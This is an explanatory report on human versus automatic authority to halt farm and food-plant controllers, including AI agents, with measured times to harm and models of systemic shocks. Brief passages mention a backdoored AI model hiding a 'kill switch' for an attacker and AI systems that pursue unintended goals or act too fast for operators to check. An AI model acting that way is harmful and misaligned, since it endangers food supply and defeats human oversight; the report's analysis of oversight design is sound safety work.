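# Human and Automatic Authority to Halt Food Production and Other Critical Infrastructure in a Systemic Shock

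## Automated control of food production and the power to stop it

Farms and food plants run much of their daily work through automatic controllers, the devices or software that determine what a physical process does next. A controller may be a timer that opens a valve at dawn, a box that speeds up the fans in a poultry barn as the air warms, or an AI agent (software that can choose and carry out a series of actions by itself) that schedules water for a whole estate. Engineers call this kind of equipment operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT broadly as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment.

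Many of these controllers can also stop what they run. A stop can save a motor, a batch of food or a worker's hand, but it can also leave animals without air or a crop without water, sometimes quickly. A unilateral halt is a stop that a controller starts without prior human approval. This section covers when a controller in food production should have the power to make one, when a person must decide instead, and how the answer changes when problems affect many sites at once.

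### Food on the official lists

Critical infrastructure means assets and systems whose failure would seriously disrupt vital functions of society. Governments keep lists of what qualifies. The two most relevant here both include food, but one defines it much more broadly than the other.

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including food and agriculture. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) page *Food and Agriculture Sector* counts about 1.9 million farms, over 700,000 restaurants and more than 220,000 registered facilities for making, processing and storing food. Nearly all of the sector is privately owned. *Foreign Ownership, Control, and Influence (FOCI) Risks*, a report for Congress (Humphreys, 2024), lists farms, grain elevators, certain testing laboratories, meatpacking plants and supermarkets as examples. A 2024 presidential memorandum reaffirmed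 the 16 sectors (CISA, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*). On 19 March 2025, however, Executive Order 14239 called for a broad rethink of preparedness policy (*Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*). The list could still change, because the memorandum is among the documents due for review, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, still counted food and agriculture among 16 sectors.

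The European Union adopted its Critical Entities Resilience Directive in December 2022. Article 2 defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system needed for an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. For food, the directive is narrower than the American version, because its annex names eleven sectors and the food entry covers only businesses engaged exclusively in logistics and wholesale distribution and in large-scale industrial production and processing. Family farms and supermarkets fall outside it. Whether a very large greenhouse or egg farm counts as industrial production is open to argument. The drinking water entry excludes irrigation, since it covers only water for human consumption. Even a business of the right type becomes a "critical entity"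 only when its government identifies it as one, which member states had to do by 17 July 2026.

An irrigation pump on an ordinary farm therefore falls within the American sector but most likely outside the European one. Being on either list does not by itself determine who may switch the pump off. The legal duties that do exist are discussed later.

### One irrigation command, from sensor to pump

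Engineers often classify industrial equipment by the Purdue Model, whose levels run from 0 (the machine) to 5 (the corporate network). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other security agencies from the US and six other countries, assigns different kinds of AI to these levels. The guidance does not deal with irrigation specifically, but the levels apply to it well enough.

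In a maize field, for example, a probe in the root zone (level 0) measures soil moisture at 18 percent. It sends the reading by cable or radio to a programmable logic controller (level 1), a small rugged computer by the pump that runs the same short program repeatedly. The program compares the reading with a threshold of, say, 20 percent. On a small farm, a reading below the threshold is enough to start the pump.

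On a large farm, the reading also goes to higher-level systems. Supervisory software (level 2) shows the manager every pump and valve on one screen and lets her change the threshold. A site-wide system (level 3) stores past readings and calculates which block of land gets water tonight, because the pumps cannot supply them all. The business network (levels 4 and 5) holds the weather subscription, the water accounts and the electricity contract. If the schedule gives this block three hours from ten o'clock, the supervisory software sends that instruction to the controller beside the pump. The controller opens the valve and closes the electrical contact to start the motor, and a flow meter confirms that water is moving.

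Software at any point on that route can stop the water, simply by cancelling the command or never passing it on.

A thermal cut-out is a separate safety device wired into the motor's own circuit. It opens the circuit when the motor gets too hot, whatever the software has commanded. It is dependable because it measures only temperature, needs no network, and cannot be reprogrammed remotely. Because it responds only to heat, it does not react to a dying crop.

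Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, can operate at several levels. CISA describes modern local controllers that run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies or hold a known safe state. It also describes supervisory-level models that warn operators of early equipment faults and site-level models that predict maintenance needs. Large language models and the agents built on them typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data that the site has exported.

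That placement is a convention that nothing physical enforces. If a farm's software supplier gives an agent the credentials to send commands to the pump cabinet, the agent has in practice moved down to the control levels, whatever the diagram shows. CISA and its partners advise that sites should preferably push data out to AI systems without granting them lasting access inward, limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and keep a way to fall back on ordinary automation or manual operation. The agencies also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. An agent that shuts an irrigation main because it suspects contamination is making a safety decision, even if its owner bought it to save water.

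### When stopping is not the safe thing to do

A safe state is the condition designers make a system enter when something goes wrong, because they expect it to do the least harm there. For most machines, that means stopping. Fail-safe equipment, such as the thermal cut-out, goes to its safe state when a fault occurs.

In many food production processes, such as ventilating a closed barn in summer, stopping is a poor response to a fault. A fail-operational design is better for these processes because it keeps the essential function going after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level, for instance by running half the fans at a fixed speed on a backup supply. The safe state can also change while the hardware stays the same. A pump that waters an orchard in June can be off for an evening without much loss. In April, the grower may be using the same pump and sprinklers to protect blossom from frost,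 and could lose the crop if a controller with "off" fixed as its safe state stopped the pump at three in the morning.

### Approving an action and interrupting one

Four terms are usually used to describe people's relation to this machinery. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* name three of them as approaches to human oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add full automation and define all four for critical infrastructure. The farm examples below are illustrations.

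| Mode | What the person does | Farm example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous operation | Sets limits in advance, then neither approves nor supervises as a routine | A pump controller waters all night on moisture readings, under a fixed daily cap |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches while the system acts, and can interrupt or take over | A weeding robot works a field while a farmhand follows it on a tablet with a stop button |
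| Human-in-the-loop | Approves the action before the system can carry it out | Dairy software proposes to dump a tank of milk and does nothing until the plant manager confirms |
| Human-in-command | Sets the goals, limits and escalation rules within which the system acts | Growers decide before a drought which crops keep their water, and at what reservoir level the controller must call a person |

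Sharma and Pursiainen call the difference between on-the-loop and in-the-loop the crucial one. For halts, it determines what happens when nobody answers. Suppose a controller messages the manager at two in the morning about shutting down an irrigation main, and she is asleep. The water keeps running if the halt needs her approval (in-the-loop), but stops if she only has the power to interrupt the halt (on-the-loop).

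Unlike approval, interruption comes after the fact, which is a weakness. An override, which lets an authorised person cancel, block or replace an automatic action, helps only if the person notices in time and the action is still reversible. The manager can turn the water back on at six, but she cannot recover a batch that spoiled in a stopped chiller.

The terms describe single actions better than whole machines. One pump controller may water autonomously, halt with a person on the loop, and restart only with a person in the loop. Usage also varies. CISA uses "human-in-the-loop" both for feeding an AI system's recommendations into an ordinary change-management process and for adding points where an operator must step in. A supplier can therefore promise a human in the loop without committing to have a person approve any action.

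For food and agriculture, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human-on-the-loop control for routine work and human-in-the-loop control wherever failure may affect safety, the environment or the continuity of supply. Read strictly, this would require human approval for nearly every large halt, since a halt interrupts supply. Yet they also assign full automation to tasks for which people are physically too slow, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds. A halt in a food plant can be too urgent to wait for approval even when its consequences call for it, and their scheme has no rule for that case. They drew the scheme from earlier literature and standards and ran no trials, and their food entry concerns field robots rather than pumps, barns or processing lines.

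### Four kinds of halt

How much a controller should be able to do alone depends heavily on why it is stopping. "Halt" covers at least four different events.

A *protective stop* is a response to an immediate danger that a sensor has measured, such as an overheating motor or a person stepping in front of a harvester. The evidence is direct, and there is little time to act.

A *precautionary stop* rests on a forecast or suspicion of danger. For example, a model flags canal water as unusual and closes the intake before anyone has tested a sample. When the danger is rare, most of these stops can be false alarms, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose real contamination occurs in one hour out of every 10,000, and a detector that never misses it also raises a false alarm in one hour out of every 1,000. Over 10,000 hours there will be one true alarm and about ten false ones, so roughly ten halts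 in eleven would be spurious trips, automatic stops with no real danger behind them. CISA accordingly tells operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and warns that false alarms cause needless downtime and distract the staff who must sort them out.

A *commanded stop* comes from outside the site. The sender might be a water authority, the head office, the machine's manufacturer, or a criminal with a stolen password. The controller may have no evidence of its own that anything is wrong, so whether it should obey depends on whether the command is genuine and the sender has the right to give it. Sharma and Pursiainen mention that a compromised AI model could contain a concealed "kill switch" and behave normally until an attacker triggered it. An attacker could also send commands other than a stop. GAO warns that a cyberattack could override automated controls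 and leave crops underwatered, overwatered or wrongly fertilised.

The last kind is a *stop through loss* of power, data or a signal. It happens without anyone deciding at the time, because an engineer chose months or years earlier whether a valve closes or stays open when it loses power, and whether a controller that stops receiving soil probe readings shuts down, holds its last setting or follows a fixed timetable. CISA points out that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A broken line many kilometres away can therefore cause a fault at the pump.

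An argument that settles one of these cases often fails for another. Hardly anyone would require a harvester to get human approval before stopping for a person in its path, but that doesn't justify letting a model close a canal on weak evidence.

### What a systemic shock changes

A systemic shock is an event that disrupts many sites or sectors at once, so that they cannot rely on one another for help. Examples include a regional blackout and a faulty software update to a popular brand of controller. Failures in other sectors can also disrupt the food sector. CISA lists its critical dependencies as water, transport, energy and chemicals. GAO describes a 2021 ransomware attack (in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment) on a single meat company. The attack shut some of the world's largest slaughterhouses and caused meat shortages in the US and other countries.

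The harm done by a halt depends on how many sites stop at once. Neighbouring farms and warehouse stocks cover the loss when a false alarm closes one farm's intake. But if five hundred farms run the same controller on the same forecast service, one bad forecast can close all their intakes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Each halt may look sensible on its own farm, and the controller's soil and pressure readings don't show how many other farms are stopping at the same time.

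Damaged communications change the oversight mode without anyone deciding to change it. When the phone network is down, neither approvals nor overrides can reach the controller, so a halt that requires a person's consent cannot happen, and a halt that a person could normally interrupt becomes, in effect, fully autonomous. Stops caused by loss of signal also become more frequent.

Staff are also scarce, especially for restarting equipment. If forty pump stations have tripped and each needs an hour of one technician's time, including travel, a technician working ten hours a day reaches the last one on the fourth day, even if the original fault was brief. Control room operators struggle in a crisis too. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that neither AI systems nor people are sufficient alone, because AI systems fail when events exceed the assumptions in their models, while stress and too much information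 narrow people's attention and lead them to misjudge. They recommend a human-in-command approach for such situations. But when communication lines are down, operators can govern a pump only through limits already programmed into its controller.

A shock gives reasons both to restrain controllers and to let them act. It makes mass spurious halts far more harmful, but it also leaves machines running with nobody nearby to stop them.

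The power to halt a process includes three separate powers, which are to start a halt, to prevent one and to restart afterwards. A motor's thermal cut-out may start a halt, nobody should be able to prevent it, and a person should inspect the motor before it runs again. For a precautionary stop on canal water, a quite different arrangement may be sensible, in which a manager can block the halt and the controller can reopen the intake once a test comes back clean. Who holds each power therefore has to be decided separately for each process and each kind of halt, first for an ordinary day and then for one when many sites are in trouble, communications are down and staff are scarce.

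## How quickly a halt does harm: measurements and models

The process safety time is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. To prevent that harm, someone has to receive the alarm, understand it, and restore the process or provide a substitute within that time. A manager may have days to respond to a stopped irrigation main, but only fifteen minutes if the fans stop in a full poultry house in July.

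### Barns without fans

Animals in a closed barn give off heat, moisture and carbon dioxide, which the fans remove, so the barn starts to heat up as soon as the fans stop.

Some of the best measurements come from research on how to kill flocks deliberately. After bird flu spread through US egg farms in 2015, *Evaluation of Ventilation Shutdown in a Multi-level Caged System* (Eberle-Krish, Martin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a farm could kill a flock by sealing the house and switching off its fans. The researchers put 144 laying hens in a sealed chamber with about 0.12 cubic metres of air per bird, close to the industry norm, and drained the drinking water. With the temperature outside at about 24 °C, the air in the chamber warmed from 23 to 39 °C in under two and a half hours. Humidity rose from 74 to 87 percent in the first 35 minutes, which made it harder for the hens to cool themselves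 by panting. After three and three-quarter hours, all but four of the hens had died.

Advice to growers gives much shorter times. Auburn University's *A 10-Point Guide to Successful Tunnel Ventilation Management* warns that heat and humidity reach lethal levels within 10 to 20 minutes of a power cut, depending on the birds' age. (Tunnel ventilation uses large fans at one end of a house to pull air along its whole length.) University of Kentucky's *Emergency Ventilation* says poultry survive only 20 to 30 minutes above 97 °F (36 °C) in still air. Neither cites a trial. The Kentucky figure can't be a universal limit, because the four hens that survived the experiment had spent at least 75 minutes above 97 °F.

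Starting conditions probably explain the gap between minutes and hours. The chamber began at 23 °C, whereas growers run tunnel fans when a house is already hot. Nimmermark, Gustafsson and Nilsson (2008) modelled Swedish barns from the heat the animals produce and the properties of the building, and found that the type of animal matters too. In unfavourable conditions the air could warm by as much as 10 °C in under 30 minutes, roughly three times the average rate in the hen experiment. Barns with 90 kg pigs or nearly full-grown broilers (chickens raised for meat) heated faster than barns with cows or laying hens, and light buildings heated faster than heavy ones. Barns could reach high temperatures even when it was only 5 °C outside.

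The Swedish team also used a tracer gas to measure how much air leaks through five empty buildings with the fans off. Conventional buildings let in far less than the minimum the animals need, while one uninsulated, less airtight building let in well over it, so a draughty old shed can be safer than a modern one in a power cut.

The evidence for pigs is thinner. The American Association of Swine Veterinarians' *Ventilation Shutdown Plus* (2020) reports that heat and humidity rise rapidly within 30 minutes, but it relies on a 1990 simulation and two case studies from 2000. *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine* found no published experiment or field study validating the method in pigs. It adds that experts agree the temperatures that kill also cause suffering, so the harm starts well before the first death.

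These times assume that nobody intervenes, but in practice somebody usually does. Nimmermark and colleagues sent questionnaires to 180 farms, and more than 90 percent of the 120 producers who answered the question had at least one power failure a year. None had lost animals to one. Cattle and pig farmers mostly opened doors and windows by hand and ran a generator off a tractor, while poultry farms relied largely on automatic systems. These results suggest that farms can usually manage ordinary power cuts when someone is close by. However, an equipment specialist quoted in 3tres3's *Alarm warning to pig farmers* (2017) points out that an audible alarm doesn't help a farmer who is 20 minutes away on a hot day.

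Automatic backup removes the time a person needs to reach the barn. The University of Kentucky describes side curtains that drop open when an electromagnet loses power, and generators that start without anyone present. According to WATTAgNet's *Poultry industry copes with record heat*, extreme losses now occur only where both the power and the backup fail. But some Swedish producers complained that false alarms had opened their vents in winter and chilled the animals. Temperatures that are too high or too low for newly hatched chicks can raise deaths in the first week from 0.7 to 14 percent, according to *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System*.

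### Processes that carry a reserve

Most other parts of the food chain carry a reserve, such as water in the soil or cold in a stack of frozen pallets. The time available is roughly

time to harm = (reserve at the halt − lowest safe reserve) ÷ rate of loss.

The examples below use assumed values to show the arithmetic. They are not measurements.

In the maize field whose probe reads 18 percent moisture, the plants have 48 millimetres of water left if their roots reach 60 centimetres down and they can draw water until the soil is at 10 percent. At 8 millimetres a day in hot weather, that lasts six days. If growth suffers below 14 percent, losses begin after three days. If the pump had stopped just after a thorough watering, the field might have lasted more than a week. Young maize may catch up after a dry spell, but maize that runs short of water while flowering sets fewer kernels, and later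 watering doesn't replace them.

Hydroponic crops grow without soil, so they have much less water in reserve. If lettuces in shallow channels have 100 millilitres of water per plant around the roots, and each takes up 40 millilitres an hour on a hot afternoon, the water runs out two and a half hours after the water pump stops. Deep tanks hold far more, but the roots in them may run short of oxygen if the air pump has stopped as well.

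A dairy cow keeps producing milk when milking stops, and she has limited room for it. A delay of a few hours mostly causes discomfort and some lost yield, while repeated missed milkings raise the risk of udder infection. The backlog can last much longer than the stop. If a milking robot is normally busy 21 hours a day, a six-hour stop leaves it with more than five hours of missed work and only three spare hours a day to do it in, so it needs almost two days to catch up.

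At harvest, the grower's reserve against a halt is spare time. A machine that picks 10 hectares a day needs nine days to pick 90 hectares of vegetables. If the crop stays saleable for ten days, the machine can stand idle for one day without loss, and the grower loses 10 hectares for each further day. Ripe grain usually lasts longer in the field, but how long depends on the weather. A week's halt in dry weather may do little harm, while a one-day halt can cause large losses if it falls on the last dry day before two weeks of rain.

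How quickly a cold store warms without refrigeration depends on its size and contents. If 20 kilowatts of heat leak into a store holding 500 tonnes of frozen food, the stock warms by one degree in about 14 hours (assuming a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree). Warming from −20 to −10 °C takes nearly six days, although the outer pallets warm sooner. A room holding 5 tonnes of chilled food, with a 5-kilowatt heat leak, warms by about one degree an hour.

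When a slaughter line halts, how soon animals are harmed depends on where they are. *Killing for purposes other than slaughter*, a scientific opinion on killing poultry on farms, advises killing a bird within 10 seconds of head-only electrical stunning, because it can otherwise regain consciousness. A slaughter line using the same method would face a similar limit, so it should kill the birds it has already stunned before it stops. Animals waiting in lorries have perhaps hours before they are harmed, depending on the heat. Those still on farms have days or weeks before they crowd their pens or outgrow the plant's equipment. *The Rise of Heatstroke as a Method of Depopulating Pigs and Poultry* describes both problems after COVID-19 closed US slaughterhouses in 2020.

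A shop with enough stock for three days of normal sales runs out three days after deliveries stop, or after a day and a half if worried customers buy twice as much.

| Process and conditions | Time to first loss | Time to severe loss | Can the loss be recovered? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers, tunnel-ventilated house in hot weather | Minutes | 10–20 minutes | No | Advice from Auburn University |
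| Caged hens, sealed chamber, 24 °C outside, no water | Heat stress before first death | 97% dead after 3.75 hours | No | Experiment by Eberle-Krish and colleagues |
| Pigs of 90 kg, unfavourable conditions | Up to 10 °C warmer in under 30 minutes | Not established by experiment | Heat stress partly, deaths no | Calculation by Nimmermark and colleagues |
| Milking | Hours after a missed milking | A day or more | Partly | Rough estimate |
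| Lettuce in shallow hydroponic channels, hot afternoon | 2–3 hours | Same day | Brief wilting yes, dead plants no | Worked example |
| Maize in flower, soil at 18% moisture | 3 days | 6 days | No | Worked example |
| Vegetable harvest with one spare day | 2nd idle day | Grows by 10 hectares a day | No | Worked example |
| Grain harvest | Days to weeks | When bad weather arrives | Partly, by drying | Rough estimate |
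| Chilled room, 5 tonnes | Hours | Within a day | No, once food is unsafe | Worked example |
| Frozen store, 500 tonnes | About a day for outer pallets | About 6 days | Rarely, once food thaws | Worked example |
| Slaughter line, birds already stunned | 10 seconds | Same | No | By analogy with *Killing for purposes other than slaughter* |
| Slaughter line, animals still on farms | Days | Weeks | Partly | Rough estimate |
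| Shop with 3 days' stock | 1.5–3 days | Same | Yes, once deliveries resume | Worked example |

### A year without the grid

These times all assume that the rest of the food system is working. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) instead models a worldwide loss of electricity that stops industry from making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. A huge solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions, coordinated cyberattacks or an extreme pandemic could cause such a loss.

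They divided the world's farmland into grid cells and fitted one equation each for maize, rice, soybeans and wheat:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is a property of the cell, such as nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate or soil, and each β is a weight fitted to actual yields from around 2010. The study then recalculated the yields without the inputs that a world without power would lack.

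In the first year, farmers lose powered irrigation and have only leftover fertiliser and pesticides. The fertiliser covers about 12 percent of normal use, and the pesticides cover a similar share. Tractors keep running, because the world's diesel stocks exceed a year of farm demand for oil products. After the first year the stocks are gone, and people farm with draught animals and manure.

| Crop | Yield loss, first year | Yield loss, later years |
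|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

North America and Oceania lose the most, almost 48 percent in later years. Africa loses about 26 percent, with little change between the two phases, because its farms depend less on bought inputs. Some regions could lose up to 75 percent.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because the equation compares places that farm differently today. Regions that have always lacked irrigation have crops and planting dates suited to that, which a region whose pumps stop in June would not have. The model also fits poorly at the low yields the scenario produces. It estimates that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which suggests that some of its weights reflect other differences between regions. It leaves out improved crop varieties for lack of data, which Moersdorf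 and colleagues think makes their estimated losses too small. But they also remove diesel-powered irrigation in the first year even though tractors still have fuel, which probably makes that year's estimated losses too large.

The model has no prices either. A critic quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* says that farm households respond to economic incentives. Very high food prices would presumably draw labour and land into farming, though fertiliser can't be made without factories.

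The scenario is an extreme case for automated halts, because a bad software update that stopped every pump in a region for a week would leave the tractors, fertiliser and grid intact. Even so, with everything else held constant, maize yields in the model are about 40 percent lower in cells with no irrigation than in cells with the most.

### How a poor harvest reaches importers

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) fed the later-year losses from that model into a network model of world trade in the same four crops, based on the tonnes traded between countries in 2022. If a country's yield falls by 30 percent, the trade model cuts each of its exports by 30 percent. In the model, most countries lose between 25 and 50 percent of their food imports.

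The team also modeled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, whose soot would dim sunlight worldwide. The median fall in wheat yields is similar, but most countries now lose 50 to 100 percent of their imports, because the losses fall heavily on the main exporters. The number of halted farms is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends greatly on whether those farms supply other countries.

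The proportional rule is convenient but probably understates importers' losses. Suppose a country harvests 100 million tonnes, eats 70 million and exports 30 million. After a 30 percent loss, the model still assumes it exports 21 million tonnes, but a government that feeds its own people first would export nothing. The model also excludes new trade links, which errs in the opposite direction, since importers would look for other sellers. Jehn and colleagues leave out wider economic effects and any damage to industry beyond the yield losses.

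Reserves also matter in models of a single country. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) models how the United States might cope if all its farming stopped at once and it could not trade. Large food reserves would give the country time to scale up alternative foods. The study assumes that people, power and factories are unharmed, and it describes an instantaneous total loss as unrealistic. A shock that also damaged the grid would leave the country much less able to produce those foods.

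### Why many stops cost more than their number suggests

Jehn's and Moersdorf's teams both repeat a description of the food system as "robust, yet fragile", able to absorb small shocks but increasingly vulnerable to large ones. Suppose, for example, that a region has 20 slaughterhouses, each of which can take 10,000 pigs a day and normally takes 9,000.

If one of the 20 plants closes, the other 19 can take its 9,000 pigs a day, because together they have room for 19,000 more. If two close, the remaining plants have just enough room for the 18,000 displaced pigs. With three closed, 10,000 pigs a day have nowhere to go, and with six closed, 40,000. The surplus quadruples when closures double from three to six because the spare room absorbs only the first two closures. Each later one adds 10,000 pigs a day to the surplus by displacing 9,000 and removing room for 1,000.

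Recovery follows the same pattern. A ten-day closure of three plants leaves a backlog of 100,000 pigs, which takes five days to clear once the plants reopen. If six plants close for ten days, clearing the backlog takes twenty days.

The length of halts matters as much as their number. A dairy with a day's room in its tanks loses nothing if the processing plant stops for twenty hours, but it has to pour milk away if the plant stops for thirty. Once storage is full, each further hour of a halt does as much harm as it would without storage.

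Farms also share emergency help. A farmer whose generator fails on an ordinary day may be able to borrow one, but in a regional power cut the neighbours need theirs, and a barn with 20 minutes to get power back can't wait for one to come free. Many farms can also run low on fuel at once if they all run generators for long hours in a heatwave. WATTAgNet mentions a farm in its power company's load management programme that ran out of fuel just when it needed its generator.

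Outside help may depend on the kind of emergency. In an outbreak of animal disease, US authorities direct the response and provide staff and resources. Baysinger (2021) describes a pig farm that was preparing for breakdowns during a public health outbreak and did not expect to get staff or resources from the authorities.

### When carrying on does more harm

Sometimes running the process spreads the damage. Suppose a bottling line fills 10,000 bottles of milk an hour and a sensor suggests contamination. If a laboratory test takes six hours and the line keeps running, the plant will have filled 60,000 suspect bottles. If the test is positive, the plant loses that milk if the bottles are still in the warehouse, but if they have gone out to shops, people may fall ill, and a recall can't undo that. Halting dispatch is therefore most urgent, and holding the bottles for six hours costs little if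 there is room to store them. Whether to stop filling as well depends on how likely the contamination is and how long the raw milk will keep.

Infectious disease can also make delay harmful. The 2015 bird flu outbreak led to the destruction of 49.6 million birds in the United States, and Eberle-Krish and colleagues note that the slow pace of killing infected flocks was suspected of helping the virus spread. *The Rise of Heatstroke as a Method of Depopulating Pigs and Poultry* explains that US policy is to kill every bird on an infected site, ideally within 48 hours of a presumptive diagnosis.

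In such a case, the movement of birds, eggs, vehicles and people has to stop immediately. The fans should keep running while vets confirm the diagnosis and choose a method of killing. A controller that shut down a whole broiler site on suspicion of disease could kill the flock by heat in under half an hour, although the policy allows about two days for the decision.

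## The arguments over who may halt, and a rule for deciding

A needless halt can kill a flock, and a late one can put contaminated milk in the shops. The argument over who should hold the power to halt is largely about which of these errors a design should guard against. It has produced four positions:

- People should approve consequential actions.
- Machines should act where people are too slow.
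- A machine may stop a process, but only a person may restart it.
- A controller should reduce a service rather than end it.

A farm can combine them, because its fans may need a different arrangement from its pumps.

### Human approval and unfamiliar events

The main argument for approval is Sharma and Pursiainen's point that a crisis can exceed the assumptions in an AI model. A system without an adequate rule for its situation may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They add that infrastructure is so tightly connected that an error can spread far from where it began.

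Suppose a model that monitors canal water was trained on data from ten ordinary seasons, and a flood upstream then turns the water brown. The model might mistake harmless silt for contamination and close the intake, or dismiss the odd readings as a sensor fault while sewage flows in. The canal manager has heard about the flood on the radio and can ring the treatment works to find out whether it has overflowed. Her approval is valuable because she can get information the model lacks.

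A person's approval adds much less if she sees only the model's own readings on a screen. She may also be asleep or judge badly under stress. The argument for requiring approval is about learned models, so it doesn't justify making a motor's thermal cut-out wait for permission.

### Acting where people are too slow

A long-standing principle of automation design is that the human must have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether this is right depends on the situation, and they use probability theory to show why. In their main example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. A computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself:

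chance that a warning prevents the accident = d × n × r

chance that automatic braking prevents it = d × n

Here d is the probability that the computer detects the danger, n the probability that it detects that the driver has failed to brake, and r the probability that the driver responds to the warning in time. Since r cannot exceed 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as the warning does. With illustrative values of 0.95 for d, 0.99 for n and 0.8 for r, the warning prevents 75 percent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 percent.

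False alarms are equally frequent in both designs, but their consequences differ. A false warning irritates the driver, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the computer gather evidence for longer before it responds. This suits automatic braking better, because a warning has to leave the driver time to react. Similarly, a farm controller that is allowed to close a valve by itself can take more readings before acting than one that must give a manager half an hour to answer, so giving it the power to halt could reduce false halts.

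The argument applies less well to food production, because a car that has braked is usually fairly safe, but a barn without fans is not. The formulas also assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently, which may not hold when one power or data fault affects both.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software security, proposes testing whether human approval is possible by comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, designers must either let the system act without approval of each action or not automate the task. For example, a manager who needs half an hour to drive to a barn and inspect its fans cannot usefully approve an action that has to happen within fifteen minutes.

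### Authority on paper and in practice

A person with the power to approve or interrupt a halt may not be able to use it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes nominal authority from effective control. Operators may rely too heavily on an AI system's recommendations. The system may meet its specified objective in a way that defeats the operators' purpose, or pursue a different goal when conditions differ from those in its training. It may also act too fast for anyone to check.

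They propose judging a system by the time from the start of an incident to its effective containment. That includes detecting the problem, checking the alert, interpreting it, escalating it, approving a response, carrying it out and confirming that it worked. Suppose a farm's software detects a ventilation fault within one minute, but each of the other six steps takes four minutes. Containment then takes 25 minutes, which is too long for a full poultry house in July, even if the manager has full formal authority to act.

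Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources for their review, but classed only 40 as relevant to control authority and only 23 as relevant to the spread of failures between systems. The sectors they chose include energy and water but not food. Their review is therefore more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how often they occur.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that approval is a formality unless the reviewer has evidence she can use, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in and a way to change the result. Their paper is a conceptual analysis of extreme risks and reports no trials, but a farm can easily check itself against these conditions. A manager who receives the text message "Close intake 4? Y/N" has the authority and the means to act, but no evidence and perhaps no time.

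### Stopping without the right to restart

Many designers could accept a compromise in which a controller may stop a process but only a person may restart it. A stop often needs less evidence than a restart. A sudden drop in pressure justifies closing a valve for a few minutes, but reopening it is safe only if someone has found the cause. Restarting can also be dangerous in itself, for instance when a worker has reached into a stopped conveyor to clear a jam. Sharma and Pursiainen come close to this position. They assign service restoration to human-in-the-loop control because errors at that stage may cause major physical, social or environmental harm.

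Research on software agents gives the position some indirect support. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that statistical models that took account of an agent's past errors predicted its later ones better than otherwise identical models that did not. This held both for coding agents and in a benchmark of 950 multi-step task runs. If farm controllers behave similarly, a controller that has just halted a pump wrongly is more likely than usual to make another mistake soon, and someone should check it before handing control back. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their coding test contained only 52 errors, and none of the data came from infrastructure.

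The compromise works badly when many sites stop at once, because one technician may need days to reach them all. For some equipment, the requirement makes no sense even on an ordinary day. For example, nobody should have to drive to a barn to restart the fans after a two-second dip in the power supply.

A more workable arrangement is to let the controller restart a process when an independent measurement confirms that the cause of the halt is gone and no person could be in danger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise bases the level of automation partly on whether there is a check independent of the system taking the action. A clean laboratory sample can serve as that check for a canal intake. A person should restart a conveyor that workers clear by hand, because sensors may not reliably show that everyone has stepped back.

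It also matters how firmly a controller can block a person's attempt to restart. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. With hard protection, the computer ignores the steering wheel for a while, and with soft protection, it makes the wheel stiffer but the driver can still turn it. A pump panel could similarly reject the manager's restart command or require her to confirm it twice. Requiring two confirmations is better if the controller is often wrong and a mistaken restart would do little damage.

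### Reducing a service instead of ending it

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching a system off is an adequate safeguard only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Shutting down a full barn in hot weather fails the last condition, yet arguments about who should stop a system often assume that stopping is safe.

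The alternative is a fail-operational design, in which the controller might close one branch of an irrigation main or slow a processing line while someone investigates. Thapa and colleagues want plans for AI incidents to include degraded or manual operation, and Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups and procedures for working under degraded conditions.

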